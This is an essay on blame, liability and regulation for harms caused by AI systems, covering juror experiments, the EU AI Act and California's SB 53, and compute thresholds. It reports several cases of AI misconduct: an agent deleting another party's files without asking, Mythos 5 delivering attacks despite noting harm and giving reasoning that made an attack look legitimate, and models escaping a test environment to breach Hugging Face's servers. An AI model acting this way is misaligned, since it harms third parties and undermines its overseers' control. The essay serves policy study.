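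Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model with stories about AI. In one, the owner of an online electronics shop shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The shop owner manages the server but ignores two emails advising him to back up his files. The neighbour gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, but doesn't mention the shop's files. The agent finds the server full, assumes old order records no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. The shop loses $100,000.

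Both men helped to cause this, but neither intended it. The shop owner had promised to look after the server and could have prevented the loss by keeping a backup. The restaurant owner could have warned the agent about the other files but had no duty to protect them. The model therefore predicts that people will blame the shop owner more.

None of these questions is about consciousness. The agent fits much of the model easily, because it deleted the files and could have asked first. Whether a program can have an obligation is the difficult question.

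The model was better at predicting which party would get more blame than how much blame each would get. When participants' own answers ranked one party above another, the participants gave that party at least as much fault 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. But participants who gave identical answers about two parties assigned them shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

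### An experiment with mock jurors

The mock jurors were 199 university graduates in the United States, who took part online. Each judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000. The other three stories involved a faked kidnapping call, a dieter who damaged his kidneys, and an unpublished novel that leaked through a chatbot. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test, under which someone is at fault only if they failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

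The jurors then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Jurors faulted the AI system much more often for the deleted files and the leaked novel than for the other two stories, in which the company had done nothing to cause the loss.

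One juror gave the agent 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted files because it hadn't checked with anyone. Another gave it 35 per cent and thought the agent could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it. Neither juror had to decide what the agent understood, because a test of reasonable care compares conduct with a standard.

Next, the researchers told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the case of the leaked novel, an author had emailed the book to a friend, who uploaded it to a chatbot, and the company then used it as training data. Three jurors had started with identical verdicts on that case.

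| Verdict | Author (victim) | Company | Friend (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second verdict | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the system's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the other parties in the same proportions and scaled them up to fill the gap:

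Author: 10 / 85 ≈ 12 per cent

Company: 40 / 85 ≈ 47 per cent

Friend: 35 / 85 ≈ 41 per cent

Juror C made the author and the friend look worse and the company look better, although nothing in the story had changed.

Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of blame to the victim or user "leakage", and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure compares each second verdict with juror A's method, so both B and C count as leaking blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system, or 73 per cent. The proportional measure compares each verdict with juror B's method, so only C counts. It found leakage in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 per cent. (It leaves out two verdicts that had given the AI system all the fault, because there was nothing to scale up.)

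The 73 per cent figure depends on the view that a company should take all of its system's blame, as an employer often does for an employee. Many people hold that view, but a juror who doesn't isn't mistaken. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from the two stories in which the company hadn't contributed to the loss, so giving the company the system's share would have contradicted the facts. The 27 per cent figure is better evidence that removing the AI system changed how jurors saw the people who remained.

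The shift can cost a victim a lot of money, for example if each defendant pays only for its own share of the $100,000 and the friend has no money.

Under juror A's verdict: the author gets 55 per cent × $100,000 = $55,000

Under juror C's verdict: the author gets 30 per cent × $100,000 = $30,000

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that US states should make careless AI companies and users "jointly and severally" liable. The author could then collect the friend's share from the company as well. That wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

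Jurors might also abuse such a rule by inventing a little fault for a rich company. In the last round, the researchers taught some jurors rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to who pays, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least half to blame. Those jurors crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned the rule. In one of the ten, the juror cut the victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to let him recover money, and gave the same reasons as before.

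### Do people blame machines because they see a mind in them?

At the end, the jurors rated how far the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings barely predicted whether they had blamed the systems in the stories. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings. Both could easily be due to chance.

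This is weak evidence that seeing a mind in a machine makes no difference. Someone could think her own chatbot feels nothing and still imagine the agent in the story differently. Two-thirds of the jurors also gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in which to detect a correlation.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked people about the machine itself. They gave 513 Americans a story about "Jarvis", who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions rain diluted the fertiliser, and in others a drought made many local people ill.

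Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution, or wanted it, as they were to say so of the employee. The researchers also offered more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, in case participants were speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. Participants didn't prefer the cautious descriptions for the robot.

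Yet when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they even blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a real injury may prompt people to look for a human who is "really" responsible. The difference between the two outcomes was barely statistically significant, so the result needs replicating. But *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, similarly found that more harmful or unfair outcomes increased blame for a system's designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the system.

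People can attribute a guilty mind to a machine without blaming it as they would blame a person. Perhaps they use "knew" to describe what the robot would do, but see blame as calling for a response that only a person can give.

### Why the experiments disagree

Studies of self-driving cars seem at first to contradict each other. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, about crashes caused by a lone driver. Participants blamed an automated driver more than a human one for the same mistakes. They blamed both less in complex situations, where blame averaged about 47 out of 100, than in simple ones, where it averaged about 73.

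Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars with two drivers, one in charge and one ready to step in. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether human or machine. When both drivers failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In a study of 786 people, a machine in charge scored 68 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility if its backup was another machine, and 57 if its backup was a human. Participants had rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

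How much people blame the machine therefore seems to depend heavily on whether a human has also done something wrong. If nobody else has made a mistake, the machine is the obvious one to blame. Blame for the machine may also partly be blame for its maker, since Awad and colleagues found that participants gave the car and the company similar ratings.

Who chose the harmful act also matters. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States scenarios in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, and varied what its user had asked for.

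| What the user asked for | Blame for the AI system (0–100) | Blame for the user (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Money, by unspecified means | 74 | 50 |
| Neither, because the system chose both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the person a rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that had made the same choice. Franklin and colleagues found the opposite pattern for drivers. People may hold machines to a higher standard when harm comes from a failure of skill, as in most crashes, but find it easier to condemn another person for a deliberate wrong such as hacking.

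Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from how they asked about blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone heavily. The mock jurors had to divide 100 per cent of the blame among the parties, so if they blamed the AI system less, they had to blame someone else more. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the story, participants blamed the user less, while blame for the AI system hardly changed, even though separate ratings let them blame the developer without blaming anyone else less.

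People can also blame a machine for harm and still expect the company behind it to pay. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), also by Lima and colleagues, respondents held both users and developers legally responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of its designers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

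One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks.

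On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. According to MIT Technology Review, the first headlines blamed Uber, but within days the coverage had turned to the driver's distraction. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but in September 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received probation.

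The driver deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber was also at fault, because it had chosen a test that depended on a person staying alert while the car drove itself, which people do badly.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public makes allowances for this weakness. They told 250 people about a car that drives itself well for a long time, then suddenly asks its driver to take over, and crashes when he fails to. In some versions he had been using the entertainment system, and in others his mind had wandered to dinner or a holiday.

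Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able than an attentive one to prevent the crash, but they blamed him more. On a 100-point scale, they rated drivers 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. A driver who chooses to read the news arguably deserves the extra blame, because he caused his own inattention. That is harder to say of a driver whose mind drifted, but participants blamed him about as much.

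### What lay judgements can show

These experiments can't show that an AI system or a person deserves blame. Many people once blamed witches for failed harvests, but their agreement didn't make anyone guilty. Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken to blame machines, but argue that the practice will eventually gain moral and legal significance if it becomes widespread. Widespread blame could certainly change the law, but a survey can't establish whether a machine meets the philosophical conditions for blame, such as responding to moral reasons.

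The word "blame" is also ambiguous. Awad and colleagues point out that people may blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes without thinking that anyone should punish the fire. Some participants who "blamed" a car may likewise have meant only that it caused the harm.

The experiments can, however, reveal inconsistent judgements. Juror C put the author's fault at 10 per cent and then at 25, but scaling up accounts for only about 2 of the extra 15 points. The author had done nothing new, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Similarly, anyone who thinks blame should depend on what a person could have prevented has to explain why people blame the daydreaming driver so much.

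Experiments like these are most useful for predicting what juries and the public will do. Such predictions need some caution, because real jurors hear lawyers and argue with one another, whereas these participants read short stories alone. If the pattern in the driving studies holds in court, manufacturers will face too little pressure to fix faulty cars whenever a human driver has also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues therefore think that legislators may need to set safety standards for such cars instead of leaving this to juries.

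## Should rules depend on what a system can do or on what it understands?

Legislators in Europe and California have based their AI safety rules mainly on what systems can do. If the rules covered only systems that understand what they are doing, a developer could call a philosopher to testify that its model understands nothing, and the regulator could call another to disagree. If they disagreed about conscious understanding, neither could prove the other wrong. A rule that was more lenient towards systems with moral understanding could also favour dangerous ones. Mythos 5, for example, could carry out an attack even after writing that it would harm a real person.

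### Two laws based on capability

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, for instance by endangering public health or security. A model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

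That is hard to judge before a model exists, so the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per fragment of text for each adjustable number in the model.

200 billion adjustable numbers × 10 trillion fragments of text × 6 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

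The developer of this model would have to notify the European Commission, but could argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers must test models in the category, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining developers a year later.

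The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes any later training. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

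In Europe, evidence about what a model can do may override the compute threshold in either direction. California defines a frontier model by the threshold alone, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations isn't one, whatever it can do. California's law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

### "If the conduct had been committed by a human"

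SB 53 raises the question of guilty minds in its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
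- evading the control of its developer or user
- acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft

Murder and theft require a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order drugs without human review, and 60 patients die because the system confuses micrograms with milligrams. A pharmacist who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on the list, while one who ordered the same doses to kill the patients would be guilty of murder. The definition doesn't specify which pharmacist the system should be compared to.

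The law's comparison to a human could mean a human who did the same thing with whatever guilty mind the crime requires, in which case the 60 deaths count. It could mean a human whose state of mind resembled the system's, in which case they don't, because the system was only confused. Or it could mean a human about whom a jury knew only the outward facts, and then the answer depends on whether the doses looked like a mistake. Cyberattacks avoid this problem because the law lists them without comparing the system to a human, although it doesn't define "cyberattack" either.

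The first reading best suits the purpose of the law. The definition specifies which disasters developers should plan for and isn't used to convict anyone. Developers also can't know, when they write a plan, what a future system will intend. In a criminal statute, the same reading would be unfair because it would allow a conviction on proof of the act without proof of intent. Florida's attorney general also left out intent when he said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

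Under SB 53, a developer's liability does sometimes depend on its state of mind. A developer isn't liable for a false statement about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) would apply much more of the existing law to machines. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and break the law whenever it helps the user and they are likely to get away with it. A human accomplice may refuse to take part, or may later testify in exchange for a shorter sentence, an incentive that doesn't apply to an AI agent because it has no sentence to serve.

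They worry most about government. In one example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note ordering the pharmacy to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. American law may prevent him from suing the state, but he can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue it, because it isn't a legal person. The pharmacy staff wouldn't be liable either, since the system deceived them.

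O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it without having to give it any rights, the reverse of a baby, who has rights but no legal duties. They argue that an agent should have duties if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour to fit. We blame the attacker for a stabbing, not the knife, but if a knife could tell that it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

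In practice, developers or users would have to make sure that their agents obeyed important laws, and in high-stakes settings such as government they would have to show this in tests before deploying an agent. Those tests would measure the agent against its duties. The proposal is therefore closer than it first appears to the view of Ayres and Balkin, who regard AI programs as technologies and hold that only people and companies are responsible for them.

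Abbott and Sarch would probably still object, because the "rights creep" they describe begins with a machine that has duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems should ever become legal persons, so their proposal doesn't rule this out. A legislature could avoid the risk by imposing the duties only on developers and users, and describing in detail how their AI agents must behave.

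### Laws that require a state of mind

Many of the laws that an agent would have to follow refer to knowledge or intent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely consist of a disposition to pursue some end, which a machine could have without any feelings. They also think that the law should choose whichever approach protects people best, even if nobody ever learns what a machine's mental states really are. They suggest several:

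- inferring a state of mind from the circumstances, for instance by treating an agent as knowing whatever information it received during the task
- reading the reasoning that the agent wrote down as it worked
- examining the model's internal workings, as researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge pattern
- leaving out the mental element

The paper illustrates the last approach with the business crime of making a false written statement to obtain property, while knowing that it is false or being reckless about whether it is. An agent that never made a false statement when seeking someone's property would comply with this law, regardless of what it knew. To avoid confusion with the human crime, the law could call the machine's version "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk. The paper also considers a narrower version, which would treat the act as a violation only if a reasonable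 person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

This narrower version could also solve the problem with SB 53's wording. The hospital's system would have committed "murder*" if a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the patients to die. Someone with a pharmacist's knowledge would have expected doses a thousand times too large to kill them, so the case would count.

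The other approaches are less reliable. The first test counts a system as knowing whatever it has been told. By that standard, Mythos 5 knew that the software maintainer was a real person, because the researchers had said so. The test gives a clear answer, but an agent may receive hundreds of pages during a long task and not use the sentence that matters. A system's written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, made an attack look legitimate.

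Leaving out the mental element does little harm when the only consequence is that someone retrains or withdraws an agent. Hart objected to Wootton's similar proposal for people because it would make it harder for them to plan their lives, but a machine that wants nothing has no such plans. His objection does apply if a court uses the machine's "murder*" to convict an engineer who took every reasonable precaution.

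### The case for testing capability

Researchers can test whether a model can break into a server by giving it one to attack. People who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree on the result, and a regulator can act on it before anyone is hurt, for instance by requiring better security before a developer releases the model. The dispute over the Chinese room argument has lasted more than forty years, and a regulator who waited for it to end would have to leave dangerous systems unregulated in the meantime.

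Capability tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. A model may fail because it had poor instructions or lacked a tool that someone will later give it. Consistent failures can still be informative. For example, a model that fails at every task that takes a person a day is unlikely to manage a month-long project.

The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how this kind of reassurance has weakened. Researchers and companies kept building harder tests, and for a time they could cite the scores as evidence of what models couldn't do. By early 2026, models were coming close to the top of some of those tests too. A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report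 that the abilities that could speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

It is hard to show that a model can't do something dangerous, which is a practical problem for rules based on capability. But this doesn't favor rules based on understanding, because understanding is even harder to measure. A regulator that can't rule out a dangerous capability can assume the model has it and require precautions until the developer provides evidence that they aren't needed.

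### Training compute as a substitute

Both laws use the number of training operations, often called *compute*, as well as tests to decide which models they cover, because a developer can calculate compute before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether they are simple, whether developers can apply them early, and whether outsiders can verify them. Compute meets these criteria fairly well, although companies usually keep their figures secret. But it measures what went into training a model rather than what the model can do.

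In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These were not frontier models under the definition in California's SB 53. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic has clarified that the figures include the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Another user replied that the statement covers only "most" models, and that Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

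This can happen because training methods improve. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year.

After one year: 3 × 10²⁶ / 3 = 10²⁶ operations, right at California's threshold

After two years: 3 × 10²⁶ / 9 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below it

After four years: 3 × 10²⁶ / 81 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, below Europe's threshold too

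A model with the same abilities is just as dangerous when it takes less computing power to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company has recommended since June 2026 that the training threshold for large developers be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, a threshold ten times lower would offset only about two years of progress.

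The same trend would weaken international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres, as backslashN points out. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the easier it is to train one somewhere inspectors aren't watching.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using *pretraining loss* alongside other measures. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model typically gives the fragment that comes next a probability of one in eight, its *perplexity* is 8. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both fall as predictions improve. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

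Loss is a better measure of ability than compute is, because it measures the result of training. But Kaplan explains that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to do tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they break into computers.

A compute threshold is a reasonably good signal that a model needs testing, which is roughly how Europe uses it, but it is a poor way of deciding what the law covers. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027, and on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology asks academics, companies and others for their views on the definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies the law to influence AI rules elsewhere.

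### What capability leaves out

Rules based only on capability would treat an honest locksmith and an equally skilled burglar alike, though only the burglar is inclined to break into homes. In the simulated attacks on outsiders, Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code and Opus 5.5 never did. A test of hacking ability would have missed that difference. Rules based only on capability would also give developers no credit for making a model less inclined to attack.

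How much credit a model's good disposition deserves depends on who controls the model. If a developer lets people download it, someone can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so its disposition offers little protection and its capability matters most. If the model stays on the developer's servers, its disposition deserves more weight. But disposition is usually harder to test than capability, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual but can't demonstrate an ability it doesn't have.

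Lawmakers have started to take disposition into account. Under SB 53, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a draft of Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models that directed developers to consider a model's "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have.

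Regulators also need to be able to talk about what a system believes and wants, because this helps them predict its behavior and choose the right repair. Of Lagioia and Sartor's imaginary robots, the one that didn't know about its patient's allergy needs better information, while the one that killed on purpose needs different aims. An investigator can tell such cases apart by taking the intentional stance, without deciding whether the system is conscious.

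Rules based on capability should also take account of understanding, because functional understanding is part of what makes a system capable, and a lack of moral understanding may show up in how it tends to behave. A safety regulator can test for both through the system's behaviour and doesn't need to know whether it experiences anything.

### Prevention, compensation and punishment

Regulators can use a system's capabilities and dispositions to decide whether to restrain it, but these are a poor basis for punishment. Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. If courts convicted AI companies whenever their systems did serious harm, a conviction would no longer show that a company had behaved badly. The public would find it harder to tell reckless companies from unlucky ones, and reckless companies could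 more easily pass themselves off as unlucky.

One solution is to use different tests for different purposes.

| Purpose | What the rule would depend on | Whether a guilty mind would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | The system's capability, disposition and access | No |
| Compensating victims | Who should bear the cost, given who profits and who could have reduced the risk | Usually not |
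| Punishing wrongdoing | The fault of people and companies | Yes |

Existing law follows this pattern to some extent. The EU AI Act classifies models by capability, but the Commission can fine their developers only for intentional or negligent breaches. Europe's product rules compensate people without proof of carelessness, and California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from blaming a machine's autonomy. SB 53 fits the pattern less well, because a developer can owe a penalty for innocently failing to publish a document. But the penalty is civil and the developer could easily have published the document, so the penalty carries little of the condemnation that Feinberg described.

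Under this arrangement, no decision has to wait for the others. A regulator can suspend an agent the day after an accident, the victim can recover her losses within months, and prosecutors can spend years investigating whether anyone was reckless. It works less well when all three decisions depend on the same evidence.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, the kind that rules based on capability encourage. The test was meant to help prevent harm, but it gave the models an opportunity to cause it. Testing is still worthwhile, because without it a company might learn what its models can do only after releasing them. But the rules have to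 cover how companies run the tests, including whether the models can reach the internet.

The existing rules covered this breach only in part. McCandlish says that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left the incident outside the scope of regulation. Even for a model above the threshold, SB 53 requires a report only in limited circumstances, such as when someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk causes harm, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the incident was reportable under European law but warns that future ones may not be. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

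TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing power after the breach instead of going to court. That figure doesn't show what the breach cost Hugging Face. A rule that made developers pay for such breaches without proof of fault could cover the cost of investigation and repairs, so the victim wouldn't have to rely on public pressure. Europe's new product rules wouldn't do this because they compensate individuals, not companies.

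Delangue also wants OpenAI to release complete records of what the models did. Those records would help other companies prevent similar breaches, but they could also help Hugging Face prove its losses and help a prosecutor find out whether OpenAI's staff had ignored warnings. A company that fears prosecution therefore has a reason to release as little as possible, so the threat of punishment can make similar breaches harder to prevent.

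American aviation law offers a partial solution. People suing over a plane crash can't use the official accident report as evidence, so investigators can concentrate on preventing the next crash. Plaintiffs can still get the underlying facts in other ways. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but it doesn't prevent the attorney general from using them against the developer. A legislature could bar prosecutors from using the report itself but still let them demand the original logs and emails. Protecting the logs and emails too would go too far, because a reckless company could then shield its most damaging evidence by reporting it.
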